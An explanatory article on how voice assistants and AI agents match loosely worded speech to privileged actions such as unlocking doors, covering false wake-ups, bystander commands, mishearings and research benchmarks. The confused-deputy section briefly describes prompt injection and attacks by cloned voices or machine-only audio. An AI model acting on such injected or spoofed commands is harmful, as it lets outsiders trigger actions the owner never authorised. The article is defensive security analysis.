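# Fuzzy intent matching and unsafe privileged actions in voice assistants and AI agents

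## How a spoken request becomes a privileged action

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song, setting a timer, or sending a command to a lamp or a lock. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's assistant have done this on phones and speakers for about a decade. AI agents, which are language models connected to other software, now do similar work from typed or spoken instructions. Neither kind of system requires an exact command. A user can say "unlock the front door" or "can you get the door for me", and the software picks the available action that scores as the best fit, even when the wording is loose. This process is called fuzzy intent matching, where the intent is the action the system infers the user wants.

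A bad match that plays the wrong song wastes a few seconds. Bad matches are more serious for privileged actions, which are expensive, sensitive or hard to undo, such as making a payment, unlocking a door or changing an account. A system may well choose these actions with the same matching it uses to choose a song.

### One request, five stages

Suppose someone standing in a kitchen says a wake word and then "unlock the front door".

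**Wake-word detection** processes a continuous stream of sound to decide whether the assistant should start listening. Apple's *Hey Siri* (2017) describes how the iPhone's detector works. The microphone delivers 16,000 samples a second. The software cuts them into slices of about a hundredth of a second and feeds some twenty slices at a time to a small neural network, which estimates how likely each of about twenty classes of sound is at that moment. The software then adds up those estimates in the order the sounds occur in the wake phrase. If the total passes a threshold, a larger network checks the same audio, and another comparison tests whether the voice resembles the owner's. A later Apple design adds a check on the whole utterance, including the request, that can overrule the first decision to wake.

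**Speech recognition** converts audio to text. The recogniser compares several possible transcripts, and a simple pipeline passes on only the best one. Apple's later design also uses the alternatives, treating many close ones as a hint that noise or someone else's conversation woke the device.

**Intent and argument matching** turns the text into an action and its arguments, the values that complete the action (here, which door). hassil's *Fuzzy Matching*, the documentation for a matcher used with the home-automation system Home Assistant, uses the example "set office lights to 50". The software first marks every run of words that could fill an argument. "50" could be a brightness, a position or a temperature, and "office lights" could be one named lamp or all the lights in the office. The software discards combinations that make no sense for the device, then scores the rest with statistical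 models of word order, one for each intent. If two different intents score almost the same, hassil treats the sentence as unmatched. Without that rule, saying "garage door" instead of "the garage door" could trigger a different action.

Google's *Smart Home LockUnlock Trait Schema* represents "lock the front door" and "unlock the front door" as the same command, differing only in a single true-or-false value.

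Up to this point, the system has only made guesses that later evidence could still revise. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call the next step the commitment boundary, where an interpretation becomes stored state, a plan, or a request that other software may execute. They stress that this boundary is different from the end of the sentence. When a speaker pauses, the system may have heard every word so far, but the speaker may still be about to make a correction.

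**Authorisation** permits or refuses the proposed command, based on the command itself and some evidence about the person asking. Amazon keeps voice unlocking off until the owner enables it in the Alexa app. According to the lock maker Schlage (2023), the owner then sets a four-digit PIN, Alexa asks for it before unlocking, and three wrong attempts disable the feature until the owner logs in to the app again. For some devices, the check is a separate formal stage. Amazon's *Alexa.AuthorizationController Interface 1.0* gives the example of starting a car. Alexa asks for a voice code, the software behind the device verifies it and returns a token, and Alexa then sends the original command with that token attached.

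During **execution**, the device makes the requested physical change and reports the result. In Amazon's interface, the lock's software replies with a state (locked, unlocked or jammed), and a lock that needs more than five seconds sends a holding message first. Amazon's unlock message has no parameters in its payload, while Google's has a true-or-false value and a token for follow-up messages. Neither has a parameter for how well the words matched or whose voice spoke them, so the lock receives the same command whether the match was near-certain or marginal.

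### Score and threshold

At the matching stage, Google's Dialogflow toolkit gives each possible intent a confidence score from 0.0 to 1.0, according to its documentation, *Intent matching*. If the highest score reaches the threshold, that intent is the match. If none does, the system turns to a fallback intent, where the designer has defined one. The procedure is the same whether a person "writes or says something", so a typed request to a chatbot avoids speech recognition errors but can still be matched to the wrong intent.

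Suppose a matcher receives 100 real requests to unlock a door, worded in many ways, and 1,000 other utterances. Some of the others, such as "lock the front door" and "did you unlock the front door?", share most of their words with a real request. The two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold accepts every real request and rejects everything else.

| Threshold | Real requests accepted (of 100) | Real requests rejected | Other utterances accepted (of 1,000) |
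|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 94 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 1 | 70 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the matcher rejects one in five real requests, which would annoy users enough that a product team would want to lower the threshold. Lowering it to 0.6 lets through 14 more real requests and adds 13 false acceptances. Lowering it again to 0.4 lets through only 5 more real requests and adds 55 false acceptances. At 0.4, 70 of the 169 unlockings, about two in five, come from utterances that did not ask for one. Doubling the amount of other talk that reaches the matcher would also double the false acceptances, while the number of real requests would stay the same.

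Apple's engineers faced this trade-off with the wake word. They measured false activations per hour against the share of real attempts that failed. Changing the threshold reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other, but a larger network improved the trade-off. They also made the phone more sensitive for a few seconds after a near miss, because they expected that the owner would probably try again. Since they were aiming for as few as one false activation a week, they needed thousands of hours of recordings without the wake phrase to measure the rate.

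A language model acting as an agent reads the request along with a list of available tools, then writes a tool call, a structured instruction that makes other software act. This choice is just as fuzzy as intent matching, but there may be no visible score to check. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) see this as a step backwards from older dialogue systems, which kept an explicit estimate of what the user meant. They argue that in current audio agents the model outputs an action directly, and that waiting, asking and staying silent are not choices in their own right.

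### Text in the middle, or sound all the way

The five stages above describe a cascade, in which audio becomes text and a matcher or language model works from the text. An audio language model instead takes in the sound without a separate transcript. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in such agents, describes three ways of connecting audio to a language model. Some systems pass text, some pass the continuous output of an audio encoder through a learned adaptor, and others turn sound into discrete units that the language model processes much as it does words.

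A cascade discards tone of voice and overlapping speech, and with them most of the evidence about who spoke, from where, and to whom. Early errors also affect later stages. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model then tried to deactivate "feet". However, a cascade also produces a transcript that a person or a program can inspect before the system acts. An audio language model can keep the acoustic evidence, but Xu and colleagues point out that its decisions are harder to see, particularly when planning and tool use happen inside the same model.

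The evidence so far is discouraging for using audio models to tell an owner from a guest, because a model can retain information about sound without making much use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) paired each of three audio models with a cascade built on the same language model, so that any difference had to come from how they handled sound. One of them, Ultravox, agreed almost perfectly with its cascade when sorting news stories by topic, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Pitch and loudness could still be recovered from the last layers of Ultravox and a second model, Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the directions that encoded text brought accuracy to practically zero, while erasing pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's accuracy on recognising emotion and sarcasm by only three or four percentage points. Qwen2-Audio lost 18 points on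 emotion, so the two models differ in how much they use sound.

Billa's models are old by now, and none of the tasks involved an action. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that did. In 400 paired cases, one version of a command came from the person who had started the session, speaking close to the microphone. The other came from a bystander, who said the same words after a short pause in a different voice made to sound distant, and the model was supposed to stay silent. The best of six off-the-shelf models did so in 14% of cases. Step-Audio-R1.1 picked the right tool for the original speaker 96% of the time and stayed silent for the bystander 1% of the time.

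Supervised fine-tuning made a version of Qwen3-Omni much better at ignoring bystanders. In held-out cases, it stayed silent for 91.3% of bystander commands and still chose the correct tool for every nearby command from the original speaker. Zhang and colleagues froze the audio encoder during training, which suggests that the language model was already receiving the cues but had not learned to act on them. Voice, distance and pause all changed together in the main test, so it cannot separate their effects. The held-out cases also do not show that the skill carries over to new voices.

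The evidence on noise is less settled. Billa found that cascades held up better. With background babble as loud as the speaker, his strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy, while the audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the tasks. Choi and colleagues used the same recogniser and the same source of babble, but got the opposite result on home-assistant requests. At that noise level, their larger audio model identified the intent in 33% of cases and the cascade in 26%. One plausible reason for the difference is that losing a few words is more likely to obscure a four-word command than the topic of a news story. The advantage in Choi and colleagues' study was less consistent for arguments than for intents. In one case, the audio model correctly identified a request for music but changed "rap" to "rock".

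### Three conditions for acting

A perfect transcript of "unlock the front door" does not settle whether to unlock it. Latif and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold together: the speech was addressed to the device, the speaker was allowed to ask for this action, and the system recovered the content correctly. What matters is the probability of all three at once, given the audio:

> p = P(addressed, authorised, understood | audio)

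All the conditions must hold at once, so p can be much lower than any single confidence score. If each condition held with probability 0.95, independently of the others, p would be about 0.86, and about one action in seven would be wrong. Latif and colleagues derive how high p must be for acting to be better than asking, and this threshold rises with the harm a mistake would cause.

In their example of the second condition, a guest says "Unlock the door" and the agent unlocks it. The words were clear and the guest was talking to the device, so better speech recognition would not have helped. The first condition, addressedness, is rarely an issue in text chat because every message typed to an agent is addressed to it. Most of the sound that reaches a microphone, however, is meant for someone else or for nobody.

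Wang and colleagues put the question of authority more formally. The system infers who produced the sound and whom it was meant for. A policy P then says whether that combination permits the requested operation in the current context. Written in words instead of the survey's symbols:

> granted = P(inferred source, inferred addressee, operation, context)
>
> warranted = P(true source, true addressee, operation, context)

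A security failure occurs when *granted* is 1 and *warranted* is 0, meaning that the system grants authority the policy would have refused given the true source and addressee. This happens if the system mistakes the guest for the owner and lets the guest open the door. Mistaking one guest for another is a recognition error but not a security failure if neither may open the door.

Wang and colleagues' formula covers only the first two of the three conditions, and a full account needs the third as well. If the owner says "lock" and the system interprets it as "unlock", *granted* and *warranted* are both 1 because the owner is entitled to both operations, yet the system unlocks a door the owner wanted locked.

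The formula belongs to a larger sensing-to-action model, which divides the path from sound to action into four areas: acoustic sensing; provenance and authority (who spoke, to whom, with what right); state and reasoning, including memory; and the execution of tools and actions. Two further areas span all four: the division of work between device and cloud, and changes to the model such as compression or fine-tuning. Provenance comes just after sensing and permission to act comes at the end, so the evidence about the speaker has to be preserved through everything in between. Wang and colleagues found that existing controls on execution rarely take this evidence into account.

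### The confused deputy

Even a perfectly secure lock accepts the command, because the command comes from the assistant. In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there because it had permission, and the billing information was lost.

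The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both its installer and its user and had no way to specify which it was using. He considered having it check for forbidden file names but gave up because the list would never be complete. The compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when someone granted it the extra permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer without rights to the billing file would have had no such object to give the compiler.

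A voice assistant is in the compiler's position. The owner connects the lock once, which gives the assistant standing permission to open it, and afterwards any speech it hears in the room can tell it which lock to open. Requiring a spoken PIN is an attempt to make the speaker provide some authority of their own. Least privilege, giving each component only the permissions its task needs, limits what a confused deputy can be made to do. The problem is worse for language models because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in content that a model was only meant to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

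Hardy's billing file was lost whether the customer was malicious or careless, and a door can likewise be unlocked by accident or by attack. Accidents include a television character saying something that resembles a request, a visitor talking to the wrong device, and a recogniser dropping a syllable. In an attack, someone might play a cloned voice, or audio altered so that a machine recognises words that people nearby do not notice. Both cause the system to mistake the source, the addressee or the content of the speech. The later stages then run as designed and send the lock the same message.

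A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary household sound gives a fair idea of how often to expect accidents, because accidents come from that kind of sound. The rate is less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose utterances at random. If one utterance in a thousand gets past the threshold, the attacker needs to find only that one and can then replay it.

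## Accidental activation and speech meant for someone else

Most home speakers wait for a wake word, so an accidental action usually starts with a false activation, in which the device begins listening although nobody addressed it. Two research groups counted false activations in 2020, mostly by playing television to speakers. Newer assistants and agents often keep listening after the first exchange, or all the time, so they have to determine from the speech itself whether a request was meant for them. In tests published in 2026, most did this badly.

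### Why other sounds pass for the wake word

A wake-word detector has to run all day on cheap hardware. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) describes the reverse-engineered software of a first-generation Amazon Echo, whose detector was smaller than two megabytes and used about half of the processor's time. It gave incoming sound a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.57, the Echo switched on its light and started sending audio to Amazon. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and no audio left the device. While the Echo was playing music or handling a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because its own sound makes the user harder to hear.

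The threshold has to be loose enough to recognize the wake word despite accents, mumbling, distance and kitchen noise, so other speech can also meet it. Schönherr and colleagues found that "commuter" could activate a device whose wake word was "Computer", and that unusual names caused errors, perhaps because the training recordings contained few of them. In their tests, a car horn in *The Simpsons* also activated Alexa.

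Resemblance to the wake word explains only some false activations. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun et al., 2020) reports many in which the words sounded nothing like it. Singing, foreign-language dialogue, heavy accents and low voices all seemed to raise the risk. When the researchers read the subtitles aloud, they often could not set the device off again, so the actor's voice, the background music and the room must have contributed.

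The same recording can wake a device on one playback and not on the next. The detector processes sound in short slices, which begin at slightly different points in the recording each time it plays. The background noise also varies a little. If a sound scores close to the threshold, these small differences can decide whether the device wakes.

### What the 2020 studies counted

Dubois and colleagues put seven smart speakers running four different assistants in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows at roughly conversational volume. They played all of it twice in the United States and twice in Britain, for a total of 536 hours. A camera recorded when each device lit up, and the researchers counted a false activation if the subtitles around that moment did not contain the wake word.

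Their headline figure of 0.95 false activations an hour is a peak, recorded by one Echo Dot, set to the wake word "Echo", during one show, *Riverdale*. Across all 134 hours, that device woke falsely at 53 points in the American tests, or about 0.4 per hour of material. The speaker running Microsoft's Cortana did so at 54 points and Apple's HomePod at 51. Most false activations lasted a few seconds, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted 10 seconds or more, easily long enough for a short command. The detectors also missed real wake words. "Computer" occurred 60 times in the subtitles but woke a speaker only 12 times.

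Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof room, with light sensors taped over the indicator lights. The English audio consisted of 13 samples, each 24 hours long, from television series, news broadcasts and speech datasets used to train recognisers. They played each sample twice, replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and had two people check that nobody had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

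Cortana had about 200 confirmed accidental triggers. The wake word "Alexa" had about 100, or roughly one for every three hours of material. Google's speaker had around 20, and the HomePod had fewer than ten, although the HomePod was among the worst devices in the other study.

Some of that disagreement probably comes from the counting rules. Dubois and colleagues counted every false activation, including the many that never recurred, while Schönherr and colleagues counted only those they could confirm by replaying the scene. The HomePod's triggers were among the less repeatable ones in their tests, so a replay rule would remove more of them. The studies also used different software versions and shows. Ranking products from either list would be unwise, especially now, but both studies found that the worst devices activated falsely about once every two or three hours of continuous dialogue.

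Both groups were interested mainly in privacy, so they measured listening and recording, not how often a false activation led to an action. For a false activation to lead to an action, the speech that follows has to match something the assistant can do, and the activation usually has to pass a second check.

### Broadcasts, and what vendors changed

In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego talked on air about a child who had ordered a dolls' house through Alexa. Viewers complained that the broadcast had set off their Echo speakers and that some of the devices had tried to place the same order. That April, Burger King ran a television advertisement designed to make Google's home speakers read out a description of a hamburger. Google blocked the response within hours. Whether the trigger was accidental or deliberate, the speakers had no way to tell it from a request by someone in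 the room.

Schönherr and colleagues describe two defences that Amazon was using by 2020. The first dates from May 2017. When the detector on an Echo is triggered, the device sends the first one or two seconds of audio to a larger recogniser on Amazon's servers, which checks for the wake word again. If the second recogniser does not find it, the Echo stops streaming and ignores any request that followed. All the major manufacturers in the study had a similar check.

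The server check worked unevenly across wake words. The servers accepted only 8 of 197 accidental triggers for Cortana, but about half for many of the other wake words. The researchers could not see which triggers the servers accepted, so they inferred this from how long the light stayed on.

Amazon's second defence was a list of acoustic fingerprints, short signatures of known recordings. The Echo kept 50 of them, mostly for Amazon's own current advertisements, and compared incoming sound with them before sending anything to Amazon's servers, which had a larger list. If the wake word was spoken on live television, Amazon would see many devices wake at once to the same sound and could tell them all to stop. These checks work well for adverts and live broadcasts, the sources of the embarrassing cases of 2017. They should be much less effective for a line of dialogue in a streamed series, which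 plays at different times in different homes and is unlikely to be on any list.

### Newer measurements

No one seems to have publicly updated the 2020 hourly counts for home speakers. In June 2026, Google announced that its Gemini for Home assistant had become better at filtering out accidental wake-ups (Android Authority, 2026), but this is the company's claim about its own product.

*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a study by Samsung researchers of what happens after a false activation, used 3,667 interactions from a commercial assistant. Annotators had marked 1,309 of them as unintentional. The study's motivating example is a phrase on television that resembles the wake word. The recogniser transcribes the phrase cleanly, so nothing in the text shows that anything is wrong.

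Saraswat and colleagues gave a language model the transcript, measurements of the sound and the state of the device, and had it judge whether someone had really called the assistant. The system suppressed a request only if the model was confident enough that nobody had. With the confidence threshold set at 0.90, it caught 25% of the unintentional activations and wrongly suppressed 11% of the real requests made in difficult conditions, such as noise or clipped audio. They then added a memory of earlier mistakes, which the device builds when users cancel, say "stop" or repeat a request that got no answer. The share caught rose to 41%, and wrong suppressions fell to 6.5%.

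Those gains may be somewhat overstated, because the test included some of the cases stored in the memory. Even so, the system with memory failed to reject more than half of the unintentional activations at every reported setting. Learning from users' reactions is also a poor fit for privileged actions, because the assistant gets a correction such as "stop" only after it has acted. That does little harm if it misjudged a request for a song, but it may already have made a purchase or unlocked a door, and there may be nobody in the room to correct it.

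### Addressedness without a wake word

A voice assistant has to determine whether an utterance was meant for it, and the wake word is often only a rough indicator. In the news broadcasts that Schönherr and colleagues played, people actually said "Amazon" 62 times, 13 times about fires in the rainforest and 49 times about the company. A detector that woke every time would have recognized the word correctly, even though nobody was talking to the assistant. Conversely, someone who has just switched on a lamp and adds "a bit brighter" is talking to the assistant without using the wake word.

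In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) define device-directed speech detection as separating queries to the assistant from background speech and side conversations. The researchers, mostly from Apple, trained a small detector to draw on what a large speech-recognition model had learned. This improved the detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common) by 26% for requests that open with a keyword and 19% for follow-ups that do not.

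A detector can use several kinds of evidence to judge whether speech is meant for the assistant. People tend to speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to machines than to each other. A device with more than one microphone can estimate where a voice is coming from. What happened just before is often the most useful evidence, because "do it again" can sound the same whether the speaker is talking to the assistant or to a child at the table.

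In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much that recent history helps. They work at Attention Labs, which built the system, and they tested it on 60 hours of the company's own recordings from homes and offices. Only about 12% of the speech segments were meant for the device. The version with a camera scored 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines missed requests and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.57 without the component that tracks the last eight seconds of interaction. The company deliberately included many ambiguous exchanges, so the drop would probably be smaller in an ordinary home.

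The system let through 2.1% of speech that was not meant for it, and 7.8% when a television was on. In the company's own example, a living room produces 100 speech segments an hour, 92 of them meant for someone else. At those rates, the system would let through about two of the 92 each hour, or about seven with the television on. The worst hourly rate in the study by Dubois and colleagues was lower than either, even with dialogue playing continuously, so giving up the wake word removes a crude but effective filter.

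General-purpose voice models do much worse without training for the task. In *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, Sowański, Leszczyński and colleagues (2026) generated conversations among several synthetic voices and ran OpenAI's gpt-realtime-mini on the test portion. It was supposed to respond to direct requests and to follow-ups without a wake word, and to stay quiet otherwise. It responded to 298 of the 299 turns meant for it, but stayed quiet for only 18.6% of the 3,348 turns that were not, which comes to 517 false acceptances an hour.

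The small detectors that Sowański and colleagues trained were far more selective, but they missed at least a fifth of the follow-ups. Human raters found the synthetic conversations clearly less natural than real ones, so the exact rates may not hold in a home. Still, synthetic speech seems unlikely to explain why a model answered every turn of open-ended debate between other people.

*WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta dataset of 3,842 real recordings, most of them made outdoors and more than half in noisy places. People wore smart glasses with several microphones while they talked to an assistant and to one another, loosely following scripts. The recordings cover questions, tool calls, translation and side talk, which is speech that the device picks up but that is meant for someone else. The side-talk task includes 582 recordings to which the model should not respond,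 mixed with 500 valid requests so that a model cannot do well by never responding.

Glasses are a hard case because they go wherever the wearer goes and pick up what other people say to the wearer. Lin and colleagues built single-channel and multichannel versions of a speech model. The single-channel version scored 85.6% on the side-talk task and the multichannel version scored 93.9%, with less than half as many errors. Knowing where a voice comes from evidently helps a great deal. Latif and colleagues used a separate component to decide whether an agent should act. On recordings that included WearVox, it cut the share of side talk that the agent acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%.

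### The same command from a bystander

In most of these tests, the speech a model should not respond to is also worded differently from the requests, so a model could do fairly well by recognising what a request usually sounds like. The bystander test by Zhang and colleagues, in which no off-the-shelf model stayed silent more than 14% of the time, removes that shortcut. It is part of VGBench, their September 2026 benchmark of 1,018 items. For each item, a model has to call a tool, answer in words, or stay silent.

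The benchmark has 395 side-talk recordings. In each, one person says two things in a row, one to the assistant and one to somebody nearby, and the model should act only on what was said to the assistant. Another 223 recordings contain self-talk, such as someone planning aloud, quoting a command or being sarcastic, and the model should always stay silent. The remaining 400 items are the bystander pairs, spread evenly over ten tools with real consequences. Commissioned speakers recorded the side talk and self-talk, but the voices in the bystander pairs are synthetic.

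Step-Audio-R1.1, which almost never stayed silent for the bystander, chose the right tool for 97% of the same commands given as text, so it could understand the words. Kimi-Audio had the best score for silence, but it chose the right tool for only 53% of the original speaker's commands, so some of its silence may have been a simple failure to respond. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent for 69% of the self-talk but only 7% of the bystander commands. A model can apparently recognize from the wording that somebody is thinking aloud and still ignore a change of voice.

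Zhang and colleagues also tried three methods that need no training, including extra reasoning steps and tools for analysing the sound. None stayed silent more than 6% of the time when bystanders spoke. One, built on Qwen3-Omni, stayed silent on 86% of self-talk, up from 57%, but largely because it was silent too often in general. Its accuracy on side talk fell from 39% to 23%.

Training helped much more. VoxGate, the researchers' fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Omni, stayed silent for bystanders 91.3% of the time, which makes the problem look close to solved. To see how much of that result came from the voice, the distance or the pause, Zhang and colleagues changed each one separately on the same 80 commands. They also trained another version on examples in which distance and pauses no longer revealed the correct answer.

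| Who gives the command | Distance | Short pause first | Correct response | Silent, VoxGate | Silent, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | Near | No | Act | 0% | 2.5% |
| Original speaker | Near | Yes | Act | 1% | 2.5% |
| Original speaker | Far | Yes | Stay silent | 60% | 90% |
| Bystander | Near | No | Stay silent | 35% | 66% |
| Bystander | Near | Yes | Stay silent | 50% | 82.5% |
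| Bystander | Far | Yes | Stay silent | 91% | 94% |

So a bystander close to the microphone would get a command past VoxGate at least half the time. A guest in a kitchen, or a friend walking beside someone who wears smart glasses, would ordinarily be that close. Balanced training helped considerably, but a third of the commands from nearby bystanders still got through when there was no pause.

The figures for distance are less reliable than they look, because in the tests behind the table only the command sounded far away, while the owner's earlier speech sounded close. When Zhang and colleagues made a new set in which the owner sounded distant throughout, VoxGate stayed silent about 6% of the time, down from 60%. It had probably learned to react more to a sudden change in the sound than to distance. On the new recordings it was also worse with nearby bystanders, staying silent for only 19%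 of them. The version with balanced training stayed silent for 69% without a pause and 85% with one, but its tool-calling accuracy on WearVox was 83%, compared with 90% for VoxGate.

Ignoring distant commands, even from the owner, is a cautious choice for glasses but would be wrong for a kitchen speaker, since people call to it from across the room. A home device would have to rely more on matching the voice to an enrolled person, which has its own weaknesses.

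VoxGate's self-talk results also deserve more attention. Supervised training raised the silence rate only from 50% to 52%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 60%, so the trained model still responded to about four in ten people who were thinking aloud. All of these results come from a single training run for each setting, and none involves a real bystander interrupting a real conversation. They are good evidence that training can teach a model to use such cues, but only weak evidence that 91% would hold in somebody's home.

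### From false activations to wrong actions

None of these studies gives the number that a householder would want, which is how often a device will do something expensive that nobody asked for. It is possible to see what that number depends on by multiplying the steps:

> wrong privileged actions a year = 365 × false acceptances a day × share passing any second check × share matching some action × share of those actions that are privileged

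Every rate in the table below is invented. The first column describes a speaker with a wake word and a second check on a server. The second describes an agent that listens all the time, hears 500 utterances a day meant for other people, and wrongly accepts 2% of them. Neither system asks for confirmation.

| Step | Wake-word speaker | Always-listening agent |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances a day | 2 | 10 |
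| False acceptances a year | 730 | 3,650 |
| Left after a second check | 365 (half pass) | 3,650 (no check) |
| Match some action (1 in 10) | 36.5 | 365 |
| Match a privileged action (1 in 50 of those) | 0.73 | 7.3 |

*When Speakers Are All Ears*, Mon(IoT)r Lab's web page on its television experiments, reports averages of 1.5 to 19 activations per device in 24 hours. Two activations a day is near the bottom of that range, which seems reasonable for a home where the television is off most of the time.

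At these rates, the speaker would take a privileged action by mistake about once every 16 months. Most owners would never see this as part of a general problem, but a manufacturer with a million such speakers would be responsible for 730,000 wrong actions a year. The always-listening agent would make ten times as many, or about one every seven weeks in each home. It has to be much better at rejecting speech meant for someone else before it can do without a wake word.

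The last two shares matter as much as the acoustic ones, and designers can change them more easily. If the agent could reach only a fifth as many privileged actions, and other speech therefore matched one a fifth as often, its total would fall from 7.3 to about 1.5 a year with no improvement in listening.

Multiplying average rates works only if the accepted speech is otherwise ordinary talk. An advertisement can contain the wake word and a complete order in one sentence, so the one-in-ten and one-in-fifty reductions no longer apply. They also don't apply when a bystander says "unlock the front door" near an always-listening agent. Those words already match a privileged action, so unless the agent asks for confirmation, it can avoid unlocking the door only by judging who was speaking and to whom.

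## Misheard words that change the action

Software can take the wrong action because it misheard one word, even when the right person made the request to the right device. Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which weights every word equally. This makes it a poor measure of danger, because a few words in a request largely determine the action.

### Two errors with the same score

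Word error rate compares the recogniser's transcript with what the speaker actually said. It counts the fewest word changes that would turn one into the other:

> word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) uses the request "Set the temperature to 22" as an example. If the recogniser writes "a" instead of "the", one of the five words is wrong, which is an error rate of 20%, but the system still sets the temperature to 22. If it writes "32" instead of "22", the error rate is the same, but the system sets the temperature to 32.

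Word error rate can score a harmless error as worse than a dangerous one. If someone says "could you please set the temperature to 22" and the transcript reads "set temperature 22", five of the eight words are missing. The error rate is 62.5%, but a matcher would probably still choose the right action. Dropping "not" from "do not unlock the front door" reverses the request, but the error rate is only 17%.

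Wang and colleagues built a test called SpeechEvalX to find out how much the type of word matters. It contains 594 spoken requests from two existing benchmarks. The right response was a single tool call in 540 cases and no call in the other 54. Three speech recognisers transcribed the requests, and a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose the action. The researchers also gave the model the correct text as a baseline for the mistakes it makes without any mishearing.

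With the correct text, the model chose the right action 82.3% of the time. With transcripts from the three recognisers, whose word error rates were 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%, it did so 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% of the time. The recogniser with the fewest word errors led to the most correct actions, so word error rate is a reasonable way to compare recognisers overall, but developers can't use it to identify which of the remaining errors are dangerous.

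For that, the researchers took 210 of the requests and made seven versions of each. Each version changed one word of a different type, using the same kind of edit. The second and third columns below show the results. The last column covers the recognisers' own mistakes on all 594 requests.

| Type of word changed | Correct actions lost, minus those gained (of 210) | Net loss, percentage points | Recogniser transcripts with this error that led to a wrong action |
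|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 54 | 25.7 | 20 of 42 |
| Number, date or time | 46 | 21.9 | 35 of 104 |
| Name | 36 | 17.1 | 37 of 128 |
| Word that indicates the intent | 26 | 12.4 | 23 of 87 |
| Other argument value | 20 | 9.5 | 29 of 159 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 6 | 2.9 | 19 of 201 |
| Any other word | 3 | 1.4 | 17 of 236 |

The least harmful errors were also the most common. A developer could therefore lower the word error rate considerably by fixing small words, yet barely change how often the assistant does the wrong thing. The last column is consistent with the controlled edits, but it is weaker evidence because a transcript can contain several errors at once.

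Across all seven types, the edits turned a correct action into a wrong one 216 times. In 103 of those cases, the model picked the right tool but filled in a wrong value. In 48 it left out an argument or added an invalid one, in 42 it chose the wrong tool, in 17 it was wrong about whether to call a tool, and in 6 its output was malformed. Software that checks the format of a call could catch at most the 54 cases with missing or invalid arguments or malformed output, a quarter of the total. A call with a wrong value, such as one that sets the temperature to 32, can still have the right format.

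Wang and colleagues also tried to predict which edits would be harmful. They scored each predictor by how often it would rank a harmful edit above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Surface features such as the share of wrong words scored 0.62. Adding two measures of how much the meaning had changed raised the score to 0.70, adding a flag for whether the edit affected an important word raised it to 0.73, and adding the type of word raised it to 0.78. The predictor needs the correct transcript, so developers can use it to test a system, but it cannot detect mishearings while an assistant is in use.

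The exact losses probably won't carry over to current products. Qwen2.5-7B and the cross-check model, Llama-3.1-8B, are small models from 2024, and the speech was synthetic English. The edits were also equal in size, but a recogniser may be much more likely to confuse "the" with "a" than 22 with 32. Still, the two models ranked the seven word types in the same order, and a better language model would have trouble correcting a wrong number that sounds plausible, such as "send 50 dollars" instead of "send 15 dollars".

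### What changes besides the transcript

Better speech recognition may not solve the whole problem. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that audio also affects whether a model calls a tool and which one it calls. The researchers, from the business-phone company Dialpad, took 313 written requests that require a tool call and turned them into speech with six synthetic voices. They gave each of three models the original text, the audio, or a transcript of the audio made by a separate recogniser.

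| Model | Original text | Audio | Transcript of the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

The scores measure how closely each call matched the correct one. Speech lowered the scores by 1.8 to 4.8 points, and neither way of handling speech was consistently better. Part of this drop may come from the recordings. Two people checked a sample and judged that 2.3% of the clean clips and 5.7% of the noisy ones did not faithfully convey the original words.

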